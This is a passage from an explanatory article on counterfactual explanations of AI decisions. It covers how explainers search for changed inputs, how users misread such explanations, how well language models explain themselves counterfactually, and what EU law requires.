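# Counterfactual explanations of AI decisions: what they promise users and whether people recognise them as counterfactual

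## What is a counterfactual explanation, and what does recognising one involve?

A counterfactual explanation states a change to a model's input that would have changed the model's output. A model here is a program that turns data about a case into a score, a prediction or a recommendation. Lenders use models to judge applicants, and some US courts use them to estimate whether a defendant will come back for trial. A model can consist of millions of interlocking numbers, and listing them would not help an applicant. A counterfactual explanation instead describes how the output depends on the input. People make statements of this form all the time. In AIhub's interview *Counterfactuals in explainable AI* (2023), the cognitive scientist Ulrike Kuhl gives the example "If I had gotten up earlier, I would have been on time".

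### One refusal, explained three ways

Bove (2023), in *Designing and evaluating explanation user interfaces for complex Machine Learning systems*, wrote a loan refusal for an experiment with non-experts. Swann, an invented 26-year-old graphic designer who is newly self-employed, applies on a bank's website for €10,974 over 36 months to move into a flat and furnish it. The website displays a refusal stating that Swann's solvency is insufficient. The decision comes from a random forest, a model that combines the results of many decision trees. Bove trained it on the records of 1,000 loan applicants. Each record has a label of good or bad solvency and 20 features, which are items of input such as loan duration, savings or age. The data in Swann's application are the actual input, and the model's output for them is "insufficient".

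An explainer, a second program that produces explanations of a model's outputs, then searches for altered data that would get the opposite output from the same model. Shortening the loan is one alteration that works, and it can be stated as "with a loan of 26 months instead of 36, the model would have predicted adequate solvency." The counterfactual input is the altered data, with 26 in place of 36 and every other feature unchanged. In the usual notation, x is the actual input and y its output, while x′ is the counterfactual input and y′ the output it would get.

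A "because" explanation of the same refusal would be that the model predicted insufficient solvency because the loan was for 36 months. This identifies the same feature, but Swann cannot tell from it whether 35 months would have been short enough, or 12. Warren, Keane and Byrne (2022), in *Features of Explainability*, used closely matched versions of the two wordings in an experiment with an app that estimates whether a drinker is over the legal limit for driving. Some participants read that John would have been under the limit with 3 units of alcohol instead of 4. Others read that John was over the limit because he drank 4 units, and the rest read only that John was over the limit. A reader can take the "because" sentence at face value, since every number in it is true of John, but the 3 units in the counterfactual sentence are hypothetical.

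A feature-importance explanation scores how much each feature weighs in the output. For Swann, it might give the loan duration the highest score and savings a lower one. These scores describe the actual input, so Swann can't learn from them what would have had to be different. Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han (2020) compare importance scores with counterfactual explanations in *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems*. They trained a model on loans from Lending Club, a peer lending platform, and simulated a lender that refuses anyone whose estimated probability of default is above 23%. For four refused applications, they computed importance scores with SHAP, a widely used method, and the loan amount scored highest in all four. They then listed the sets of features that would have reversed each refusal if the applicant had had average values for them. One application had six such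 sets and another had fifteen. The same features had the highest importance scores in both applications, but the two had only one set in common, a smaller loan by itself.

In a variation on the second of these applications, only the loan amount and the income may change, and either change is enough to get the loan. If the lender becomes stricter by 2.5 percentage points, the applicant needs both changes, yet the importance scores stay at 0.5 each.

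### Where the idea came from

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed counterfactual explanations for automated decisions about people. They defined such an explanation as a statement that a score came out because certain variables had certain values, and that a different score would have come out if those variables had had other values and everything else had stayed the same. In their example, an applicant was refused a loan because their income was £30,000, and would have got it with £45,000. They wanted explanations that a bank could give without disclosing or explaining the model's workings, and that a layperson could use to understand a decision, contest it or get a better one next time.

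Counterfactual explanations draw on the philosophical study of counterfactual conditionals, which are sentences of the form "if A had been the case, C would have been the case". On David Lewis's account, such a sentence is true, roughly, when C holds in the possible worlds closest to ours among those where A holds. Wachter and colleagues interpreted the closest possible world as the smallest change to the data that yields the other output.

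Before Wachter and colleagues, David Martens and Foster Provost explained why a program classed a web page as adult content by finding words whose removal would change the classification. Wachter and colleagues acknowledge this work but regard it as limited to documents. Fernández-Loría and colleagues, who include Provost, call that a mistake and extend the method to credit decisions and other data. The difference matters little to readers of the explanations, because both lines of work produce the same kind of statement.

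### What a reader has to grasp

To use the sentence about the 26 months properly, a reader has to grasp three things:

1. The changed values are not facts of the case. Swann asked for 36 months.
2. The statement is about the model's output. It does not describe how loans and borrowers behave in the world.
3. The change is one that would suffice. It need not be the only one, and it does not measure how important the changed feature was.

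Recognising a counterfactual involves only the first two: knowing that the changed values are hypothetical and that they describe what the model would output. The third concerns the limits of what the statement means, and a person can recognise a counterfactual but still read more into it than it means.

A loan officer who opens Swann's file and sees "26 months" next to "adequate solvency" may conclude that Swann has amended the application, or that the website had the wrong duration and somebody has corrected it. Swann is unlikely to make this mistake, because Swann remembers asking for 36 months. The people who decide a case often know it only from the file and have no such memory to check it against.

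It is easier, even for Swann, to mistake a statement about the model for one about the world. The counterfactual does not show that a shorter loan would make Swann a safer borrower. Before interest, repaying €10,974 over 26 months instead of 36 would raise the monthly payment from about €305 to about €422, a heavier load for someone who has just gone freelance. The random forest may simply have picked up that short loans went with good solvency in the old records. Wachter and colleagues say that such a counterfactual describes what a system "believes", which need not match reality. They give the example of someone who trusts a person for being a Capricorn. That someone would trust a Leo less, but this shows nothing about Capricorns. Fernández-Loría and colleagues put it in causal terms, saying that changing the input does cause the system to decide differently, but that this need not tell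 us anything about causes outside the computer. Some researchers now warn participants in advance. In a user study in *iFlip* (2026), people rated machine-made counterfactuals of news sentences, and the instructions note that the "change in prediction" means the label the model assigns, not the true one.

Swann might also read the sentence as an offer from the bank, although it only describes one model at one time. The bank may have replaced that model before Swann applies again.

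As for sufficiency, Bove's explainer found 23 counterfactual inputs for Swann's refusal, each changing at most two features. A reader who sees only the one about duration may well think that a shorter loan is the only way to adequate solvency, or that duration mattered most. *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (Xuan, Small and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes explicated information, which an explanation states, from unspecified information, which it leaves open and a reader may supply without noticing. Here, the explicated information is that 26 months would have been enough, while the importance of duration is unspecified. When Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) interviewed nine laypeople about a credit decision for *Explanation Navigator*, seven took the features in the smallest change to be the most important.

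Why is that inference wrong? A small artificial example from Fernández-Loría and colleagues settles it. Let three features each be 1 when present and 0 when absent, and let a system act when this score is 1:

A₁ + A₂ − 2A₁A₂ − A₁A₃ − A₂A₃ + 3A₁A₂A₃

When all three features are present, the score is 1. Removing any one of them drops it to 0, so each feature by itself gives a counterfactual explanation of the decision. SHAP calculates a feature's importance by adding the features one at a time, in each of the six possible orders, and averaging the difference that feature makes to the score. A₁ and A₂ each get 0.5. A₃ raises the score by 1 in two orders, lowers it by 1 in two and makes no difference in the other two, so its importance is 0. A correct counterfactual explanation can therefore consist entirely of a feature that has no importance on SHAP's measure. Counterfactual explanations don't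 measure importance at all, though SHAP's way of measuring it may be a strange one.

A feature can also affect a decision without appearing in the explanation. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from earlier grades, an entrance exam score and race, using data known to produce a bias against black students. They then asked what changes would have given each of five students an average prediction. The answers changed both the exam score and race for the two black students, but only the exam score for the three white students. A white student who saw only their own explanation would have no sign that the model used race.

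A further assumption is that going a little beyond the stated change would also work, for example that 20 months would do if 26 would. This is true of many models, but the explanation does not guarantee it. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) describes a 32-year-old applicant whose bank suggests raising her account balance from $4,000 to $14,000. She plans to save $5,000 a year for two years. She assumes that a balance above $14,000 would also be fine, and that the advice will still hold when she is 34, although age is one of the model's features. If the model is irregular enough, both assumptions can fail even though the explanation is formally correct.

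### Why recognition matters

Some of these mistakes are more serious than others. If Swann thinks a shorter loan is the only option, Swann may miss an easier one. If a decision-maker mistakes a hypothetical value for a fact, a false statement about a person becomes evidence in that person's case, and it comes from a tool meant to make the decision more transparent.

In *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?* (2022), Yacoby, Green and colleagues showed counterfactual explanations to eight sitting US judges in the setting of pretrial hearings, where a judge decides whether to release a defendant before trial. The judges at first took the hypothetical changes for real ones. Suppose an explanation mentions that one more prior conviction would have led the model to recommend stricter conditions. A judge who reads this as a record of an actual conviction, and detains the defendant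 for it, has probably violated the defendant's right to due process. The defendants in the experiment were synthetic, but judges could make the same mistake with real ones, and these judges already used the same risk assessment in their own courts.

### How studies test understanding

One of the two ways researchers measure whether people understand an explanation is to test their objective understanding with questions that have right answers. Bove told participants, for example, that Swann considers a 26-month loan the only way to adequate solvency, and they could agree with Swann, disagree or choose "I don't know". The correct answer was to disagree. Warren and colleagues had people predict whether the app would put a given drinker over or under the limit, and counted how often their predictions matched the app's.

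However, they measure only whether someone can answer the question. Yacoby and colleagues tested judges' understanding with questions such as what the model would recommend if the defendant had one fewer prior conviction. Because the word "if" marks the change as hypothetical, a correct answer shows that the judge can read the display, but not whether the judge would have recognised the change as hypothetical without being told. Similarly, someone could become good at predicting the app's verdicts without thinking about whether John really drank 3 units.

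People use rating scales to report their own impressions of an explanation. Bove's participants rated how strongly they agreed that the explanations were understandable, complete or trustworthy, from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 6 ("strongly agree"). Warren and colleagues used a five-point version for satisfaction and trust. Ratings are easy to collect and useful, but they don't always match performance. Kuhl told AIhub that the best-performing group in her experiment rated their experience no higher than people who had received no explanation.

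Those people were a control group, meaning they did the same task without the thing being tested. Without a control group, a good score is hard to interpret, because most adults know that drinking more raises the alcohol in the blood, people improve with practice, and guessing between "over" and "under" is right about half the time. Warren and colleagues therefore divided 127 volunteers into 41 who read counterfactuals, 43 who read "because" sentences and 43 who read only the verdict, and compared their scores. What a study can show depends on what its comparison group received. Bove compared readers of several counterfactuals with readers of a single one, which tests whether more examples help but cannot show how either group would have done with none.

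## How does a program find a changed input that alters the output?

An explainer finds a counterfactual input by searching for the smallest change that works. Yacoby and colleagues write the problem in its usual form:

minimise d(x, x′) subject to f(x′) = y′

The explainer keeps the actual input x fixed and varies x′, the candidate counterfactual input. The model f gives the candidate the output f(x′), and y′ is the wanted output, such as "approved". The distance d combines all the differences between two inputs into one number. The explainer returns the candidate with the smallest distance from x among those that get the output y′.

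The condition f(x′) = y′ is awkward to search with. If nearly every small change to a refused application leaves it refused, the verdicts give no hint about which direction to try next. Wachter and colleagues therefore use the model's score and replace the condition with a penalty. Their explainer minimises

λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

where y′ is now a target score. The squared term is zero when the candidate reaches the target and grows the further it misses, and λ sets how heavily a miss counts against a longer distance. The explainer minimises the whole expression, raises λ, and repeats this until the score is close enough to the target. Training a neural network is a similar task, except that the data stay fixed and the network's internal numbers vary, so the same software can do both. A search of this kind can get stuck at a candidate that beats its neighbours but is not the best overall.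 Wachter and colleagues start from several random points and keep the best result, and the other results can serve as further explanations.

### How the distance decides the advice

Take a model that approves a loan if

0.04 · income − 0.05 · months ≥ 0

with yearly income in thousands of pounds. An applicant who earns 30 and asks for 36 months scores 1.2 − 1.8 = −0.6, and the model refuses. Shortening the loan to 24 months would bring the score to 0, and so would an income of 45. Which is the smaller change?

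In raw numbers, a change of 12 months is smaller than a change of 15 thousand pounds. But if the bank recorded incomes in tens of thousands, the comparison would be 12 against 1.5, and the income change would be smaller. The advice should not depend on the bank's units, so explainers usually divide each difference by a measure of that feature's spread. Wachter and colleagues use the median absolute deviation, which for income is the median distance between each person's income and the median income. A few very rich applicants hardly affect it.

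Suppose the spread is 10 for income and 12 for months. The simplest distance adds up the scaled differences:

d = |change in income| / 10 + |change in months| / 12

Shortening the loan by one spread adds 0.6 to the score, while raising income by one spread adds only 0.4, so the explainer leaves income alone and returns "24 months", at a distance of 1. The straight-line distance squares the scaled differences, adds them and takes the square root. Squaring makes one large change count for more than two moderate ones, so the nearest approved input becomes about 27.7 months and an income of about 34.6, at a distance of 0.83. Both answers are correct about the same model, but two applicants with identical data could be told different things, one that a shorter loan would be enough and the other that a smaller reduction in the loan's length would work if combined with a pay rise.

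Wachter and colleagues prefer the summed distance because it tends to leave most features unchanged, which makes the result easier to put into a sentence. The same example shows why λ has to rise in the penalty form. At λ = 1 the best candidate is the unchanged application, because any change adds more distance than it removes in penalty. The best candidate is 25.7 months at λ = 10 and 24.2 months at λ = 100, where the score is still about −0.01 and the model still refuses. An explainer that stops there must aim slightly past the threshold, or applicants who follow its advice will still be refused.

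The effect is just as large with real data. One law student in Wachter and colleagues' example had a grade average of 2.7 and an exam score of 18.3. With unscaled squared distance, the student would have needed a grade average of 8.4, on a scale that normally ends at about 4, and an exam score of 20.6. Scaling by the standard deviation changed these to a grade average of 2.9 and an exam score of 34.1. With the scaled sum, the grade average stayed at 2.7 and the exam score rose to 34.9.

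### DiCE, FACE and exhaustive search

A single nearest example hides the alternatives. Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2019), in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*, developed DiCE to return several at once. The user chooses how many, and the explainer adjusts all the candidates together. As *Evaluating counterfactual explanations using Pearl's counterfactual method* (2023) sets out, DiCE minimises a sum with three parts:

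average miss + λ₁ · average distance − λ₂ · diversity

According to *Algorithmic Recourse of In-Context Learning for Tabular Data* (2026), the miss is a hinge loss, which penalises a candidate for falling short of the wanted output but not for going well past it. The program again scales the distance by the median absolute deviation. Diversity is the determinant of a table of similarities between every pair of candidates. For two candidates with similarity s, the determinant is 1 − s², so it is 0 if they are identical and close to 1 if they have little in common. If similarity is 1/(1 + distance), "24 months" and "23 months" have a diversity of 0.15, while "24 months" and "an income of 45" have 0.92. With enough weight on diversity, our applicant would get the second pair. A final step can move changed features back towards their actual values as long as the output remains the wanted one.

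Flipping the output is only one term in DiCE's sum, so some of its examples may not flip it. *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (2020) reports that, with DiCE's default settings, between 96% and 100% of the examples flipped the output on one income dataset and two loan datasets. On hospital triage data, the share was between 68% and 99%.

FACE, which Poyiadzi and colleagues (2019), in *FACE*, introduced, only proposes data that already exist. It works as follows:

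1. Treat every record in the training data as a point and connect it to nearby points.
2. Remove connections that the user rules out, such as one that would make a person younger.
3. Give each remaining connection a cost, which is lower if the step is short and passes through a region with many records.
4. Mark as possible targets the records that get the wanted output with enough confidence and have enough other records around them.
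5. Find the cheapest route from the actual input to any target, using Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard method for shortest paths. The record at the end is the counterfactual input.

For our applicant, a route might run through people with incomes of 31, 33 and 34 who asked for 33, 30 and 26 months respectively. The last of them scores 0.06 and gets the loan. This end point is farther away than "24 months" on the summed distance, but somebody like that has actually applied. *Actionable Counterfactual Explanations Using Bayesian Networks and Path Planning* (2025) describes the route as a series of plausible small changes, but an applicant who sees only the end point doesn't learn the steps. *Personalized Algorithmic Recourse with Preference Elicitation* (2022) reports running the method on only a fraction of the data, because the memory it needs grows with the square of the number of records.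 The explanation then depends partly on which records were sampled.

If there are few features, an explainer can try every combination of their values. The risk assessment in Yacoby and colleagues' study of judges has nine risk factors. They went through all the combinations and kept those that differed from the defendant in one factor, were consistent, and changed the recommendation. A record with a violent conviction but no convictions at all, for example, would be inconsistent. Unlike the other methods, exhaustive search guarantees that if it finds nothing, no single change would have altered the recommendation. But it soon becomes impractical as more features are changed at once. With 20 features of ten values each, there are 180 single changes, 15,390 double changes, and 10²⁰ possible inputs.

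### What makes an example a good one

Researchers judge the results by criteria that partly conflict:

- Validity: the model really gives the other output for the counterfactual input.
- Sparsity: few features change.
- Plausibility: the counterfactual input looks like data that could occur, usually in the sense that it lies near real records.
- Actionability: the person concerned could bring the change about.

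The distance d measures proximity, or closeness to the actual input. The basic problem guarantees validity and proximity, but it doesn't account for plausibility or actionability unless somebody builds them into the distance or restricts the candidates.

A search can return examples that flip the output but make no sense. In the law school data, race was 0 for white students and 1 for black students, but Wachter and colleagues' search at first returned values such as 0.3 and −1.0. They fixed this by running the search once with race held at each permitted value and keeping the result nearer to the original input. For a model of diabetes risk, they also kept every feature within its range in the training data.

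Limits on individual values don't help when each value is possible but the combination is strange. Wachter and colleagues treat the features as independent, so their explainer can change one and leave another that would normally change with it. They defend this approach for people who want to check their file for mistakes, since an error in one entry needn't come with an error in another. The defence is weaker for people who want to know what to do.

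A model also gives outputs for inputs unlike anything in its training data. If someone with an income of 2 applies for a 36-month loan, the nearest input our model approves, by summed distance, is a loan of 1.6 months. The arithmetic is right, but a lender who has never made a loan that short has no evidence about how such loans turn out.

Thibault Laugel and colleagues described a further problem with irregular models in 2019. Such a model can have small, isolated regions of "approved" that arose by accident in training and contain no real approved applicant. Laugel and colleagues call a counterfactual unjustified if no continuous path links it to a real, correctly classified example of its new class without leaving that class. Our loan model has no isolated regions, so even the seven-week loan could count as justified, though it is implausible. *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified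 Images*, by Delaney, Pakrashi and colleagues (2022), cites Laugel's group for the finding that in some domains 30% of explanations from methods that generate new data points could lie outside the distribution of the data.

In the extreme case of images, changing many pixels by tiny amounts can make a classifier assign a different label while a person sees no difference. Security researchers call this an adversarial perturbation, and Wachter and colleagues point out that it is essentially a counterfactual. It is valid and very close to the original, but it explains nothing to a human viewer.

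### Is the smallest change the easiest to understand?

The usual argument for minimal changes is that they give a reader less to take in. Delaney and colleagues studied what people do when they make the changes themselves. They gave 42 computer science students in Dublin 50 handwritten digits that a neural network had misread. For each image, the students saw the network's answer and the correct one, then drew or erased pixels to help the network label the digit correctly. Half of the students were told to make the smallest possible changes. Four explainers, including Wachter and colleagues' method, produced counterfactuals for the same images.

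The students changed the images far more than three of the four explainers did. The fourth, Revise, builds its images with a generative model, and its changes were about as large as the students' or larger. Students who were required to make minimal edits changed less than the other students, but still more than the machine methods. Delaney and colleagues averaged the drawings for each image before measuring them, but this cannot explain why the students' changes were larger, because an average drawing is never farther from the original than the individual drawings are on average. The network's mean confidence in the intended digit was 0.94 for the students' edits and 0.62 for Wachter and colleagues' method. People also made different kinds of changes. In a pilot with five participants and 30 doodles, the network misclassified a helicopter as a mushroom. The participants added rotor blades,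 while the explainers altered a few pixels almost invisibly.

I would not take this as showing that larger changes explain better.

The students did not know where the network's threshold lay, so they had good reason to overshoot it, and their task was to correct a mistake rather than explain one. No one in the study read an explanation and answered questions about it. The result does undermine the claim that minimal edits imitate how people construct counterfactuals.

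In *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?*, Liedeker, Ell and colleagues (2026) compared people's ratings of counterfactuals with seven computed metrics, including the number of changed features, the distance from the actual input and the distance from the training data. They used one explainer to produce counterfactuals for models that classify mushrooms as edible or poisonous, estimate obesity levels and predict heart disease. They selected 85 examples, and 167 online participants each rated 12 of them for accuracy, understandability, plausibility, detail and satisfaction. Each example received about 24 sets of ratings.

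Across all 85 examples, only the "trust score" correlated significantly with the combined rating (r = 0.31). This metric measures how much nearer the counterfactual input lies to real examples of its new class than to those of any other class, and is unrelated to human trust. The other six metrics had correlations below 0.1 in size. Within the mushroom dataset, several metrics had correlations between 0.38 and 0.64 in size, which Liedeker and colleagues read as a preference for fewer and smaller changes. For obesity, they found signs of a preference for fuller explanations, and for heart disease they found nothing significant. Combining the metrics did not help much. They tried all 127 possible combinations, and the best one accounted for about a third of the variation in satisfaction ratings for the heart disease examples, the case they present in detail.

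With 25 to 30 examples per dataset, the study could reliably detect only large correlations, so modest ones may exist. The examples also came from a method that favours closeness and plausibility, which may have left too little variation in those metrics to reveal a correlation. Still, a small distance alone is not enough evidence that users will find an explanation good.

Distance may also fail because people differ in what they count as a small change. In *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations*, Choudhury, Leicht and colleagues (2025) showed 20 online workers 20 refused loan applications, each with two alternative changes that would have led to approval. One was nearer on an unweighted distance, and the other was nearer on a distance that the researchers had weighted by how hard they thought each feature was to change. The workers chose the first in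 63.81% of cases, so the weights made the distance a worse guide to their choices.

In the main study, 41 people took part in two interviews. Choudhury and colleagues used 25 choices from the first interview to estimate how hard each person found it to change each feature. They put these personal weights into the summed distance:

d = Σ wᵢ · |xᵢ − x′ᵢ| / rangeᵢ

In the second interview, participants chose the alternative that was nearer by their own weights over one that was nearer without weights 80.2% of the time. The weights can easily reverse the advice. If our applicant finds a shorter loan twice as hard as a comparable rise in income, "24 months" is at a weighted distance of 2 and "an income of 45" is at 1.5, so the explainer should suggest the higher income.

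Participants also rejected changes beyond certain limits. One would not consider any credit score above 780, because reaching it would take years of on-time payments. People showed no preference for round figures, choosing them in 50.64% of cases and exact ones in 49.26%. These findings are about which changes people prefer to make, and a person may understand an explanation but dislike the change it describes.

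### When language models write their own counterfactuals

A large language model can write a counterfactual for its own output without a search. If a user asks what would have to be different for a patient it rated as high risk to get a lower rating, the model may reply that it would have predicted low risk if the patient's blood pressure had been 110. Researchers can test this statement by giving the altered case to the same model in a new conversation.

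Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, tested whether the change flips the output and whether it is minimal. They used simple questions about income, house prices and heart disease, with two to four features each. This gave between 1,600 and 1,936 possible inputs per question, few enough to get each model's output for every input and find the true nearest counterfactual. The seven models included GPT-4.1, o3 and Claude Sonnet 3.7.

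When the researchers asked the models for a counterfactual without requesting the smallest change, the change nearly always flipped the output but was usually far larger than necessary. Only 2.89% of the answers were minimal. OpenAI's o3 flipped its output every time, but on house prices it overshot by an average of 42% of the largest possible distance. When asked how a house would have to differ to be worth over $1.5 million, it often gave the largest house available, with the most bedrooms, bathrooms and floors. When the researchers asked for the smallest change instead, the models mostly changed too little. On the income question, the share of answers that flipped the output fell from 97% to 36%. Across all three questions, 14.9% of the answers were minimal.

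Poor arithmetic does not explain this, at least in the stronger models. In a separate test, o3 picked the nearest of four inputs correctly every time. Mayne and colleagues read 30 of the reasoning texts that another model, DeepSeek-R1 70B, wrote while attempting the task. In these texts, the model compared distances correctly but never tried to predict its own answer for the altered case. Instructing it to do so raised its success rate only from 21% to 23%.

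The changed input may also fail to alter the output as intended. *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?* (Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar, 2025) tested seven models on six datasets. On school mathematics problems, most models' revisions produced the intended answer in fewer than 10% of cases. In one example, a model had to revise a problem so that its answer would become 25, but the correct answer to the revised problem was 22, and the model itself answered 26. The success rate on these problems rose considerably when the model could still see the earlier exchange, which suggests that testing an explanation within the same conversation can make it look better than it is.

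Larger models are better at editing an input to change their own output. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) had ten models rewrite film reviews and short passages so that the models would classify them differently. On film reviews, the success rate rose from 4% for the smallest Llama model to 89% for the largest. Across all the tests, each doubling in model size was associated with a gain of about 12 percentage points. The edits generally stayed close to the original text, but Kalyvas and colleagues did not test whether smaller edits would have worked, which is nearly impossible to do with free text.

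Their results also show a hint of the trade-off that Mayne and colleagues found. In one condition, the models first listed the words responsible for the classification and then changed only those. For the largest Qwen model, this made the edits to film reviews smaller but cut the success rate from 94% to 83%. The models in these studies date from 2024 and 2025, and the size trend gives some reason to expect newer models to flip their outputs more reliably. It is less certain that newer models will find minimal changes, because Mayne and colleagues saw no clear relation between a model's general ability and its performance on their task.

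*Iterative Feedback-driven Counterfactual Example Refinement* (Wang, Wang and Feldhus, 2026) describes iFlip, a program that uses a language model to write counterfactuals for a separate text classifier. It runs each attempt through the classifier and sends failures back to the language model with feedback for revision. On news articles, one language model flipped the classifier's output in 16% of cases with a single attempt, and in 73% when it could revise its attempts using its own written feedback. With revision, the texts' similarity to the originals fell from 0.86 to 0.54, on a scale where 1 means the same content.

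## What are counterfactual explanations meant to do for users?

Wachter and colleagues intended counterfactual explanations to help people affected by a decision understand it, contest it, and get a better one next time. Other researchers expect the explanations to build trust, or recommend them because people already explain things to each other this way. The explanations are also meant to let the organisations that run the models meet their legal duties without disclosing how a model works.

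### Understanding, contesting and trying again

Wachter and colleagues use "understanding" to mean knowing which facts a particular decision depended on. They would offer counterfactual explanations for favourable decisions as well as refusals, including decisions in which a human took part.

Contesting a decision often means finding a mistake in the data. EU law lets people correct wrong data about themselves, but as Wachter and colleagues interpret it, organisations don't have to tell them which data affected the decision. Someone with a large file might therefore have to check tens of thousands of items. A counterfactual narrows the search. For example, an applicant who learns that they would have got the loan with a higher income can start by checking the income on file.

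How much this helps depends on what happens after the complaint. If a member of staff decides the case again without the model, an explanation of the old decision has no practical effect on the new one. The explanation is more useful if the bank corrects the data and reruns the model, or if the member of staff still considers the model's output. Wachter and colleagues also concede that counterfactuals don't provide the statistical evidence needed to show that a model is biased against a group.

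When a refusal rests on correct data, the applicant may prefer to change their situation and reapply. The bank may have replaced its model by then, so Wachter and colleagues suggest that it could keep using the same model for that applicant, or agree by contract to grant the loan if the applicant meets the stated terms within a set time. With such a contract, Swann would be right to read "26 months" as an offer.

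### Trust and the way people explain

Wachter and colleagues regard trust as essential for the public to accept automated decisions. Xuan and colleagues (2024) describe a counterfactual explainer as simulating hypothetical circumstances in which the output would change, in order to develop trust. They cite *On generating trustworthy counterfactual explanations* (2024), by Javier Del Ser and colleagues, for this description. This statement of an explainer's purpose is not evidence that users end up trusting the model more.

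More trust would not always be good, either. Xuan and colleagues also mention researchers who deliberately produced explanations that made unfair models look fair. Users need warranted trust, which is high where the model is right and low where it is wrong. A single counterfactual gives little help with that, because the sentence about the 26 months is equally true of the model whether Swann would have repaid the 36-month loan or defaulted.

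The claim that counterfactuals come naturally to people draws on psychology. Tim Miller's 2019 review, *Explanation in artificial intelligence*, is the usual source for the idea that people who ask why something happened want to know why it happened instead of something else. Counterfactual explanations answer this kind of question. *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions* (Tešić and Hahn, 2022) gives the example of asking why a system denied a loan rather than approving it.

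Spreitzer, Haned and van der Linden (2022), in *Evaluating the Practicality of Counterfactual Explanations*, take further traits of a good explanation from Miller. People select a few causes and don't expect a complete list, and they prefer explanations that suit the situation, seem plausible and agree with what they already believe. A counterfactual that changes one or two features is selective but not necessarily plausible. An accurate explanation can also conflict with what people believe, because a correct account of a model that has learned something odd will sound odd.

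The psychologist Ruth Byrne, who co-wrote the drink-driving study, has found that people often use counterfactuals to express causes. This habit makes counterfactual explanations familiar, but Tešić and Hahn point out that it may also lead readers to treat a correlation the model has learned as a cause in the world.

### What EU law requires

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, restricts decisions that a computer makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects. Article 22 permits them only if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. If the basis is a contract or consent, the person can at least demand human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. Under Article 15(1)(h) they can also ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". The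 regulation mentions a right to an explanation of the decision only in recital 71, in its non-binding preamble.

In 2017, Wachter and colleagues concluded that the GDPR required organisations to give people a general overview of the system, but not to explain individual decisions. They proposed counterfactuals as a way to go beyond what the law required. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union interpreted Article 15 as entitling people to more than Wachter and colleagues had concluded.

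The case began when a mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer, known in the judgment as CK, a €10-a-month contract on the basis of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. When CK asked for the logic behind the assessment, Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". Yet the information it sent her indicated very good credit. An expert appointed by the Viennese court thought she should receive the mathematical formula, her value for each factor, and a list of other scores from the six months before and after hers.

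The Court held that Article 15(1)(h) gives people a genuine right to an explanation of how the mechanism works and of the result in their case. This right is mainly meant to let them express their view and contest the decision. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be concise and intelligible enough to satisfy it.

In paragraph 62, the passage closest to counterfactual explanations, the Court says that the Viennese court "could" find it sufficiently transparent and intelligible to tell CK to what extent a variation in her data would have led to a different result. This permits something like a counterfactual explanation but doesn't require one, and the Court's formal answer at the end of the judgment leaves it out. In paragraph 61, the Court also says that people must be able to understand which of their personal data the system used. A bank that told Swann only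 "26 months instead of 36" would risk failing to meet that requirement, because it would be telling him about one feature out of 20.

The ruling only partly supports the promise of secrecy. A company doesn't have to give the customer its algorithm, and a counterfactual reveals much less of a model than a formula does. But if a company withholds information as a trade secret, it must submit that information to the court or supervisory authority, which weighs both sides' interests. The Court rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied access whenever a trade secret was at stake.

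Article 86 of the EU's AI Act also gives people a right to ask for clear and meaningful explanations of the role an AI system played in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The decision must rest on the output of a high-risk system listed in the Act's Annex III, and it must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right applies even if a human made the final decision, so it covers cases that Article 22 of the GDPR does not. Annex III includes systems that evaluate creditworthiness, as Leaseurope, the leasing industry's federation, notes in *New application dates high risk AI system rules*.

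It is debatable when Article 86 starts to apply. The Act's general date of application was 2 August 2026, and *Digital Omnibus AI*, by the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, reports that a package of amendments adopted this year left that date unchanged. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas, reports that the same package postponed the rules for high-risk systems under Annex III to 2 December 2027. Article 86 is not one of the technical requirements for high-risk systems, which suggests that it already applies. However, it covers only systems classed as high-risk under Annex III, so a lender could argue that it does not apply until the later date. December 2027 is the safer date for an applicant to rely on.

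### Can people act on the changed features?

Solon Barocas, Andrew Selbst and Manish Raghavan objected in *The hidden assumptions behind counterfactual explanations and principal reasons* (2020) that a changed feature need not correspond to an action. Recourse is an action a person can take to turn an unfavourable decision into a favourable one, and "an income of £45,000" is not an action. To reach that income, the applicant would have to work more hours, ask for a raise or find another job.

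Part of the problem, as Spreitzer and colleagues summarise the argument, is that features are not independent, so an action meant to change one will often change others. Suppose a bank approves a loan if

0.04 · income + 0.1 · years in current job − 0.05 · months ≥ 0

with income in thousands of pounds. An applicant who earns 30, has been in the same job for three years and asks for 36 months scores −0.3. An explainer that changes only income will return 37.5, which brings the score to 0. If the applicant gets that income by moving to a new employer, the years in the current job fall to zero and the score is −0.3 again. The applicant has followed the advice exactly and is no closer to the loan.

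Barocas and colleagues also argue that the training data don't show how hard a change is for a given person. *Counterfactual Explanations May Not Be the Best Algorithmic Recourse Approach* (Upadhyay, Lakkaraju and Gajos, 2025) gives the example of a parent who can't take on extra shifts because of childcare, but could lower their credit card use by paying for some purchases with a debit card. A bank's records are unlikely to mention the childcare.

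Work on causal recourse answers the point about independence. Amir-Hossein Karimi, Bernhard Schölkopf and Isabel Valera proposed in *Algorithmic Recourse* (2021) that an explainer should search for actions instead of altered data. In simplified form, the problem becomes:

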